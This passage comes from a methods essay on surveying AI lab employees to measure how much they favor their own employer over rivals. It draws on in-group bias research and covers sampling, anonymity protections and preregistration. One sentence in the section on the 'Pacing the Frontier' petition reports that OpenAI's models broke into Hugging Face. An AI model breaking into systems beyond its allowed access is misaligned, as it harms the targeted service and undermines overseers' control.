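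A survey should therefore also ask staff how much of a threat they consider each rival. If Lab A's staff see Lab B as their main threat and rate it unusually low, competition may be affecting their judgment. However, they may see B as a threat because they have good reason to think it reckless. The mill study can't show whether conflict or favoritism comes first, since it measured both in the same interviews.

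Repeated surveys can help show whether loyalty leads to favoritism or results from it. *We are still better than them* (Gleibs, Noack and Mummendey, 2010) followed students through a merger of two universities. Students who identified more strongly with their old university favored it more in later surveys, and the reverse was also true. Favoritism was therefore partly a cause of loyalty as well as a result of it. If AI lab staff are similar, a strong correlation between the two would not show how much loyalty had biased their ratings. The students' jobs were not at risk, which made it easier to study identity separately from material interests. Lab employees' results would be harder to interpret because they have salaries and shares to protect.

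### Groups favor themselves on different qualities

Members of a less prestigious group may admit that another group is more capable but claim to be nicer or more honest. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* describes a study by Oldmeadow and Fiske of students at two universities. Students at the more prestigious university set themselves apart on qualities such as intelligence and performance, while those at the other did so on social skills, sociability and trustworthiness.

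Trustworthiness is one of the main qualities a survey of AI labs would measure. Staff at a lab with a weak testing record might admit this but insist that their employer is more honest than its rivals. They could be right, since a lab can be bad at testing and frank about it. But a lab's honesty is harder to check than its published test results are to count, so ratings of honesty leave more room for favoritism.

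Averaging the questions could hide differences in bias between subjects. Suppose Lab D's staff have an own-lab effect of 0.5 on testing and 3.5 on honesty. The average, 2.0, overstates their bias about testing and understates it about honesty. The same could happen at a real lab whose outside ratings are much worse on one subject than on another.

Researchers have also tried to establish whether status itself causes this pattern. In real organizations, groups with more status usually also have more power. A lower-ranking cadet might praise a superior out of respect, or because the superior has power over them. Boldry and Gaertner (2006), in *Separating Status from Power as an Antecedent of Intergroup Perception*, separated the two by creating new groups. They divided participants into groups, supposedly by taste in art, and told them that one group had done better on a problem-solving task.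 The groups then played a game for money in which the researchers controlled how much each group could affect the other's earnings. In the first experiment the groups had equal power, and in the second the researchers varied status and power independently.

Participants rated both groups on 18 traits. Some, such as creative or scientific, were relevant to the task that determined status, while others, such as funny or athletic, were unrelated to status or power. Status affected the ratings even when power was equal, and its effect depended on the trait. The overall pattern fitted the theory that people accept a known difference between the groups but look for other ways to think well of their own.

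Gleibs and colleagues make a similar prediction, drawing on Terry and Callan's (1998) research on an organizational merger. Members of the weaker partner may favor their own group on qualities that have little to do with status, while members of the stronger partner favor theirs to confirm their superior position.

For AI labs, status and power do not always go together. Meta is one of the world's largest companies but scored only 1.32 in the AI Safety Index. Analysts should therefore treat safety reputation and commercial strength as separate influences. Mistral's emphasis on its models' openness would fit the theory, since it can claim to beat larger rivals on openness, though it may value openness for other reasons.

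Favoritism may also depend on how far apart the groups are in status. Cambon and Yzerbyt had existing groups rate themselves and each other on competence and warmth. Participants favored their own group more when the difference in status was small. When it was large, they tended to see one group as more competent and the other as warmer. Staff of two labs with similar safety records might therefore be more biased than staff of labs whose records differ widely. The paper mill results suggest the opposite for the Salle, which had the lowest ratings and showed the most favoritism.

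### Executives who rate their own industry

*Fortune* magazine's annual survey of admired companies comes closer to a survey of rival firms. Executives, directors and financial analysts rate companies in their own industry on nine criteria, including management quality and social responsibility. These respondents should know more about the companies than the public does, but many of them work for a competitor.

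The published scores combine respondents from many employers, so an analyst can't use them to measure how far executives overrate their own firms. The analyst would need each respondent's employer and individual ratings, and would also need to know whether respondents' ratings of their own firm count towards its score. If they do, a large firm that supplied many respondents would gain more than a small one.

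### Judges who score the same performance

A company's true quality is hard to know, and two raters may have seen different parts of the company. Sports judging largely avoids this problem because several judges watch the same performance. If a judge from the athlete's country scores it higher than the others do, inside knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers can also adjust for how strict each judge is, as Heiniger and Mercier did in gymnastics.

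Zitzewitz (2006) used this method on Olympic ski jumping and figure skating in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*. In both sports, judges scored athletes from their own countries higher than other judges did. The size of the bias appeared to vary with the stakes, how closely people watched the event, and how subjective the part of the performance was. If lab staff behave similarly, they should favor their employer more when rating its trustworthiness than when rating whether it published a particular test.

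Science Norway reports that, in a later study of ski jumping, judges gave jumpers from their own country about 0.22 points extra. Judges' scores for the same jump normally have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so the bias was large compared with ordinary disagreement. Judges from countries that rank as more corrupt tended to favor compatriots more, though this doesn't mean the judges themselves were corrupt.

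A bias can be large in this sense and still rarely change who wins. Lyngstad and co-authors confirmed that World Cup ski jumping judges favored their compatriots in the 2006–2008 and 2015–2016 seasons, but found the bias too small to matter much to the results. It varied between countries and did not change markedly over time. A survey could likewise find favoritism at every AI lab without the favoritism changing which lab comes first.

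The other judges are not always neutral. Zitzewitz found that ski jumping judges compensated for the nationalistic bias of others on the panel, which he interpreted as a preference for fairness. Figure skating judges appeared to trade votes and judge in blocs. Compensation makes the home judge's bias look larger because the other judges score lower than they otherwise would. Vote trading makes it look smaller, as would an alliance between labs.

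Compensation would also distort a survey of AI labs. Suppose staff of Labs B, C and D expect Lab A's staff to exaggerate, and each group lowers its rating of A by 0.5 points. Lab A's own-lab effect rises from 1.0 to 1.5 although its staff have not changed their answers, and the other labs' effects stay the same. To test for this, researchers could tell a random half of respondents that no lab's score will include its own staff's ratings. If that half rates rivals higher, some respondents in the other half were probably compensating.

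In figure skating, where national federations chose the Olympic judges, biased judges were more likely to be selected. They were less likely to be selected in ski jumping, where judges were chosen centrally. Zitzewitz's data are consistent with federations wanting judges who would help their athletes. An AI lab that chose which of its employees answered a survey could bias the results in the same way, even if each of those employees answered honestly.

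Pressure can also make a judge favor someone else's country. After the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said her federation had pressured her to score the Russian pair higher. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* recounts that the Canadian pair, who had received silver, later got a duplicate gold medal. An analyst who looked only for judges favoring their own country would have missed this favoritism. In an AI survey, ratings of investors or business partners could reveal similar pressure.

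Both sports discarded extreme scores to limit such problems, but Zitzewitz found that both, especially figure skating, did so too aggressively, and that this may have contributed to vote trading. An extreme score can contain useful information, and discarding it doesn't remove all the bias. In an invented example, outsiders rate Lab D 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and its own staff rate it 5. Dropping the highest and lowest ratings leaves an average of 3.25, which is still above the lab's agreed score of 3. Excluding only the staff's rating gives an average of 3 and keeps the strictest outside rating.

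### How much of this applies to AI labs

People in workplaces, like those in sport, rated their own side higher than others' ratings predicted. The average own-group effect was 13.8 points among Brauer's four occupations (roughly 0.7 standard deviations of the individual ratings) and about 0.7 points among the mill's five departments (roughly 0.5 standard deviations). For editors who rated their own journals, it was 0.39 standard deviations. The measures differ too much to combine into a forecast for AI labs, but a lab survey that found no own-lab effect would be surprising.

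The evidence on status is much less consistent. Among the cadets, favoritism seems strongest in high-status groups, but the effects calculated for the German occupations and the mill tend to be larger in low-status groups. Van Dyke's study of Australian universities found less support for a difference by rank. So researchers have little reason to expect more bias at a lab just because outsiders rank it low, or to subtract a standard amount from its staff's ratings. There is better evidence that people favor themselves on different qualities, partly because Boldry and Gaertner tested this in experiments where they controlled status.

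The workplace samples are small and old. Brown and colleagues collected their data in 1983, and only 19 Wharf workers' ratings were usable. The mill's departments depended on one another, since a blockage in one held up the rest. AI labs instead compete for customers and staff, which might increase favoritism, as the findings on perceived conflict suggest. But lab staff often move between companies and may know their rivals better than doctors know waiters.

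A larger survey of AI labs would measure each own-lab effect more precisely, but it would not settle whether status affects favoritism. Even with thousands of respondents, six labs would provide only six effects to compare, and the labs differ in many ways besides status. Following the same employees as their lab's reputation changes would be more informative. If a lab's outside rating fell sharply and its staff began to favor it more on honesty but not on testing, that would be better evidence that losing status affects favoritism than any comparison between labs in a single year.

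## Recruiting lab staff and getting candid answers

Lab employees may ignore a survey about their employer because they are busy, distrust the researchers, or worry that someone will trace a low rating back to them. If the employees who answer think differently from those who don't, the measured own-lab effect will be wrong even if every answer is honest.

Three earlier projects dealt with parts of this problem. The oldest, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey in autumn 2019. Each respondent rated how far they trusted five organizations, drawn at random from a longer list, to shape advanced AI in the public's interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, OpenAI averaged 1.50, Microsoft 1.43,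 DeepMind 1.37, Google 1.35 and Facebook 0.58.

Some of these researchers may have rated their own employer, but the published results don't show whether they did, because they break trust down by where people studied and whether they worked in academia or industry, not by employer. The 19 people in industry who rated OpenAI gave it an average of 1.21, compared with 1.55 from 92 academics. Those 19 could have worked at OpenAI, at a rival or at neither.

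AIWI's 2026 survey of lab staff has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension. Coventry University's ethics board approved it. AIWI plans to publish a report, but web searches up to early December 2026 found no published results, so outsiders can't yet tell how many people answered.

The third project, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a petition for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories, also under the title *Pacing the Frontier*, on the day the statement came out. The list had 1,134 entries: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from other companies.

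### Why the signatories are not a sample

Anthropic's 533 signatories equal about a tenth of the 5,300 people it employed two months later, while Google's 191 are a tiny fraction of its staff. This doesn't show that Anthropic's employees worry more about AI, because the two groups signed under different conditions. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it. Staff at both companies could sign without contradicting their employer, and some may have felt they should.

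People also sign statements because they agree with them. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, gave that reason in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. How many people agree depends on the wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argued that the drafters had struck a good balance between what the letter said and who would sign it. The letter uses the word "pacing", for example, and avoids "pause" and "shutdown". A blunter text would have attracted fewer signers, and probably different ones.

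Timing also matters. The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The list had grown to 1,324 names by August 2, according to Willison, so comparing companies by the first day's count would partly measure how fast the news spread inside each one.

Even a perfect sample of signatures would not measure favoritism, because signing does not involve comparing one lab with another. Amodei signed, and so did Jacob Coxon, who publicly criticized Anthropic when he left it six weeks later.

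### Who should be eligible

The signatories include an Anthropic recruiter, a security officer in Google's cloud business and an engineer in Meta's Reality Labs. All of them work for frontier AI companies, but they may know little more than outsiders about how their employer tests its models. AIWI was more selective at the two largest companies, Google and Microsoft, where it invited only staff of Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

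A cross-rating survey should do the same and base its main results on people who build, test, secure or release models. It can survey recruiters and salespeople as a separate group. They may be just as loyal as the first group but have less inside knowledge, so a similar own-lab effect in both groups would suggest that knowledge isn't the main cause. The survey should leave out senior executives, since they speak for the company. It should include people who have worked at another of the labs, but ask them about that work history.

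Researchers also need a way to reach lab employees, since labs don't publish staff lists. A lab could supply one, but it would then know whom the researchers had invited, and it could leave out its critics. Zhang and colleagues found people through conference papers, which they acknowledge may underrepresent people in industry who work on products. Asking employees to pass the survey on to colleagues mostly reaches people who think alike. Drawing names at random from professional networking profiles is probably the best of these methods, though it misses people who don't list their employer.

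Within each lab, quotas for role and seniority prevent one group from dominating the results. In an invented example, safety researchers make up 10% of Lab A's staff but 40% of its respondents. They rate their lab 1 point above its rivals on average, and their colleagues rate it 3 points above. The survey would find an average contrast of 2.2 points, although the true figure for all staff is 2.8. Weighting the answers by each group's share of the staff corrects this, if researchers know the shares. The quota for seniority matters because junior and senior staff may see their lab differently. If Samuel Marks is right that senior staff at Anthropic are more concerned, a survey that reached mostly junior staff would overstate how favorably employees view the lab.

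### Checking employment without learning names

Anyone can claim to work at an AI lab. An early list of signatories to a 2023 open letter on pausing AI development falsely included China's president, Xi Jinping. A few forged forms can noticeably distort the results of a small survey. If 5 of the 50 forms attributed to Lab A's staff came from impostors whose contrast between Lab A and its rivals was 5 points lower than the genuine average, Lab A's own-lab effect would fall by 0.5 points.

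The list of *Pacing the Frontier* signatories gives everyone's employer but doesn't show how the organizers confirmed it. Readers can look up the 867 people who gave their names, but they have to trust the organizers about the 267 who signed anonymously, almost a quarter of the total.

AIWI describes four checks on respondents. It recruits through channels that give a first indication of who people are, asks about details that only insiders should know, monitors how people move through the form, and removes contradictory answers. But the recruitment channels may reach mainly people who already know AIWI. Former employees can answer the questions about insider details, while new employees may fail them. An impostor who fills in the form carefully would pass the last two checks.

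The checks also show how hard it is to promise complete anonymity. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its page but lists metadata on survey completion among what it monitors. AIWI may mean only that it collects nothing that could identify a person, but a nervous employee might not assume that. Anyone running a survey should list exactly what they record, how long they keep it and who can see it.

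One solution is to divide the work between two organizations. The first checks that someone works at Lab A, for example by emailing a link to their work address or looking at their badge on a video call. It then lets them pick one of several hundred sealed codes for Lab A, without seeing which one they picked. The second organization, which isn't given any names, runs the survey and accepts each code only once. The code also identifies the lab, so the survey doesn't need a question about employer.

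If someone answered a minute after getting a code, the two organizations could still use the timing to match that person to a form, so codes should start working only a day or more after they are sent. The employer may also be able to see who received an invitation at a work address. Checking badges avoids this but takes longer and requires employees to show their face to a stranger. Respondents should fill in the form on their own device and network, as AIWI advises.

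### Equity, firings and fear of identification

Employees' fears have some basis. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and The Information reports that OpenAI has since followed Anthropic in taking steps to protect whistleblowers. But employees who remember the case may still doubt that they can criticize the company safely.

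In a more recent case, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary Koch (2026) wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, says he heard that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Koch founded AIWI and campaigns for whistleblowers, so the commentary is not neutral. Still, whichever side is right, an employee who has read about the firings may hesitate to answer any outside researcher's questions.

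Whistleblower laws probably wouldn't help much. According to Sayidali and colleagues, California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A bill before Congress would cover disclosures of any "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Rating one's employer 4 out of 10 for testing is neither kind of disclosure. Researchers should therefore not suggest that the law protects respondents, and should ask only for opinions. In a comment box, respondents might reveal confidential facts or be identifiable by their writing style.

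Besides fearing their employer, lab staff may worry about their chances of being hired elsewhere. In the Movchan survey that Mousicos describes, 42% of those asked why they had kept quiet in meetings cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry, slightly more than cited equity. The respondents may not have worked at frontier labs, but the same fear could affect how lab staff rate rival labs. An engineer who hopes to join Lab B, for example, might hesitate to give it a 3. Researchers should therefore promise not to share individual answers with any lab, including the respondent's own.

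For the most sensitive questions, researchers can use randomized response, a method that gives respondents deniability. Suppose researchers ask Lab D's staff whether they think a rival is safer than their employer. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't show what that person thinks. If 65% answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of staff think a rival is safer. The method makes the estimate less precise. With 100 respondents, the margin of error rises from about 9 percentage points to 19.

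### Wording, order and "don't know"

Questions should name every lab in the same way. "How carefully does your company test its models?" reminds people of their loyalty just before they answer, more than "How carefully does Lab A test its models?" does. Questions about identification with the lab, equity and length of service should come last for the same reason. A good model for measuring trust in a lab's handling of more powerful AI is the question from Zhang and colleagues, who asked people to suppose that an organization could strongly shape advanced AI, so that everyone judged the same situation.

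The order of the labs should be random for each respondent. If employees always rated their own lab first, they might use it as the standard for all the others. Recording the order lets researchers check whether this happens.

Zhang and colleagues showed each person only five organizations because their list was long. Each company got ratings from about a quarter of the 434 people who answered the trust questions, so someone at OpenAI would probably not have rated OpenAI. If the survey covers four to six labs, everyone can rate all of them. If it covers more, it should show each respondent their own lab and a random selection of rivals.

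Staff need a "don't know" option when rating their own lab too. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* reports that earlier AIWI research found most insiders at frontier labs did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. If they had to grade that policy, their grades would probably reflect the company's reputation or their own mood.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat "don't know" answers. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with an overall mean, which would be risky in a cross-rating survey. Suppose half of Lab A's staff answer "don't know" about Lab D, and the rest give it the usual 2.5. Replacing the missing ratings with the overall mean of 5.25 would raise their average for Lab D to about 3.9 and cut Lab A's own-lab effect from 1.0 to 0.54. It is better to estimate the effect only from the ratings people gave.

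### Whether to publish results by lab

Unlike AIWI, which promises not to rank companies, a study of favoritism has to compare labs. It can still publish the comparison without naming them.

Withholding the names of staff and their labs protects the staff but makes their answers less informative. In March 2024, TIME described a report by the firm Gladstone that passed on lab employees' concerns without naming the employees or their companies. One person complained of a lax approach to safety at an unspecified lab, so readers couldn't tell which lab to worry about.

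Replacing lab names with letters may not hide much. If a table gives one lab's AI Safety Index score as 2.66, anyone can look up that it is Anthropic. A survey that promises to hide the labs' identities should publish the own-lab effects without external ratings or agreed scores alongside them. Alternatively, it could publish only the average effect and the range.

Researchers who want to publish results by lab can test how much this changes the answers. They would tell a random half of the respondents that results from their half will appear under each lab's name, and tell the other half that theirs will appear only as an average for all labs. A larger own-lab effect in the first half would suggest that some people were protecting their employer. The researchers could publish that difference as an average for all labs without breaking either promise.

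Individuals need protection because group averages can reveal one person's rating. Suppose researchers report that 41 people at Lab B gave it an average of 7.0, and that the 40 who don't work in security gave it an average of 7.1. The ratings add up to 287 for all 41 people and 284 for the 40, so the one security engineer must have given the lab a 3. Researchers should set a minimum size, such as ten people, for any group they report and for any group whose average readers could work out by subtraction.

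Individual answers can identify people even without names, because a lab may have only one person with a given role, office and length of service. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues published detailed tables instead of their full data. Other researchers could still check a lab survey's results by sending their analysis code to the survey team to run on the data.

### When most people do not answer

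Suppose Lab A has 1,000 employees. The 20% who respond have an average own-lab effect of 1.0, and the rest have none. The survey would find an effect of 1.0, but the average across all employees is 0.2. If 2,000 people responded at a lab of 10,000 with the same pattern, the estimate would still be 1.0, but its smaller margin of error would make researchers more confident in it.

Extra answers help only if they come from people who would otherwise not have responded. If reminders persuaded 400 of Lab A's other 800 employees to respond, the estimate would fall to 0.33. If the lab's critics were the most eager to answer, the survey would instead underestimate favoritism.

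Nonresponse at the other labs can also bias the results. If only people who dislike Lab A responded at Labs B, C and D, they might rate it a point lower than the full staff of those labs would on average. Lab A's own-lab effect would then be a point too high, even if all its own employees answered.

Researchers can compare respondents with nonrespondents on public characteristics. Zhang and colleagues did this with a random sample of 446 nonrespondents. 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of nonrespondents, and respondents' papers had less impact. They saw no sign of a worrying bias overall. But they could not look up how much the nonrespondents trusted OpenAI, and that kind of difference would matter most here.

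A better check is to pick 100 employees at random from those who didn't respond and try much harder to reach them, with a two-minute form and personal reminders. Suppose 70 of Lab A's 100 answer, and their average effect is 0.1. If the original respondents are 20% of the staff and these 70 represent the other 80%, the estimate is 0.28, far closer to the truth than the original 1.0. The 30 who still don't answer may differ again, but they leave much less room for error.

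Researchers can stop reminding people who have responded while keeping their answers anonymous. After finishing the form, respondents can follow a separate link to have their name removed from the reminder list. The researchers then know who took part but not what anyone said. Respondents who want to hide even their participation can ignore the link and keep getting reminders.

Zhang and colleagues offered one in every ten respondents a $250 gift card, but such prizes are unlikely to tempt lab staff with valuable equity. A short form might persuade more of them to respond. Zhang and colleagues' survey took a median of 17 minutes, and rating six labs on five questions should take less.

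### How many employees to survey

The number of respondents determines how much of an own-lab effect could be chance. Suppose 50 people answer at each of Labs A to D, and individuals' contrasts between one lab and its rivals have a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance of each group's average contrast is then 2² ÷ 50, or 0.08. The hand calculation subtracts the average of three other groups' contrasts, which has a third of that variance, about 0.027. The two variances add up to 0.107, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.33. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.64 points either way.

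Lab A's effect of 1.0 would then clearly differ from zero, but Lab C's effect of 0.5 would not. The survey needs about 167 people per lab to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5. That would take nearly 1,000 invitations per lab at the 2019 survey's 17% response rate.

| Respondents per lab (invented data) | Margin of error for one lab's effect | Effect the survey has an 80% chance of detecting |
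|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 167 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The average effect across all four labs is easier to measure. Each group's contrasts among the three labs it doesn't work for add up to zero, so the average depends only on how each group rates its own lab relative to the other three. With 50 people per lab, the standard error is the square root of 0.08 ÷ 4, or 0.14, and the margin of error is 0.28. A small survey might therefore show that staff overrate their employers on average, but not which lab's staff do so most.

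For the same total number of respondents, equal groups give more precise estimates. Suppose the 200 respondents were split roughly in proportion to the four main companies in *Pacing the Frontier*, with 96 from Lab A, 59 from B, 34 from C and 11 from D. The margin of error for Lab D would nearly double, to 1.2. Lab A would have almost twice as many respondents, but its margin would stay at about 0.63 because its effect also depends on ratings from the other labs' respondents, and there would be fewer of them.

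These figures assume that people answer independently. Colleagues on the same team share information and opinions, so 50 people from five teams tell researchers less than 50 people from 50 teams. If the contrasts of people on the same team correlate at just 0.1, 50 respondents from five teams of ten provide only about as much information as 26 independent respondents. Researchers should therefore invite people from many teams.

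Surveying more employees can't make up for having few labs. Suppose everyone at Labs A to D answered, making the own-lab effects of 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 exact. Their average of 1.1 would be correct for these four labs. But if researchers treated the labs as a random sample of AI labs, the average would have a margin of error of about 1.0 either way, because four labs are too few to show reliably how much labs vary. Only adding labs would narrow that margin, and there are few frontier labs to add.

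### What to decide before seeing the answers

An analyst who knows the results can change them by choosing different weights, dropping suspicious forms or switching to another external rating. Preregistration prevents this by putting a dated plan on record before anyone sees the answers, as Zhang and colleagues did on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The plan for a cross-rating survey should state:

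- the labs, the units within them, the eligible roles and the minimum length of service
- how researchers will find employees, confirm where they work and remove duplicate or forged forms
- the exact questions, the scale, the order of the labs and the external rating that matches each question
- the target number of respondents for each lab and role, the closing date, and the number below which a lab drops out of the analysis
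- the one question and the one estimate that will count as the main result
- the formula for the own-lab effect, including weights and the treatment of "don't know" answers
- how large an effect would matter, and what result would count as evidence that there is no such effect
- how to allow for running many tests, since six labs and five questions make 30 tests, of which one or two would look significant by chance even without any favoritism
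- which pairs of labs have a known feud or alliance, and that the report will give results with and without their ratings of each other
- what inside knowledge, self-selection, different standards and strategic answering would each predict, and which tests will separate them from favoritism
- how researchers will follow up people who don't answer, and that they will report response rates for every lab, or only overall if they have promised to hide the labs
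- what they will publish by lab, the smallest group they will report, who can see individual answers and when they will delete them
- that they will publish the main result whatever it is, along with any departures from the plan
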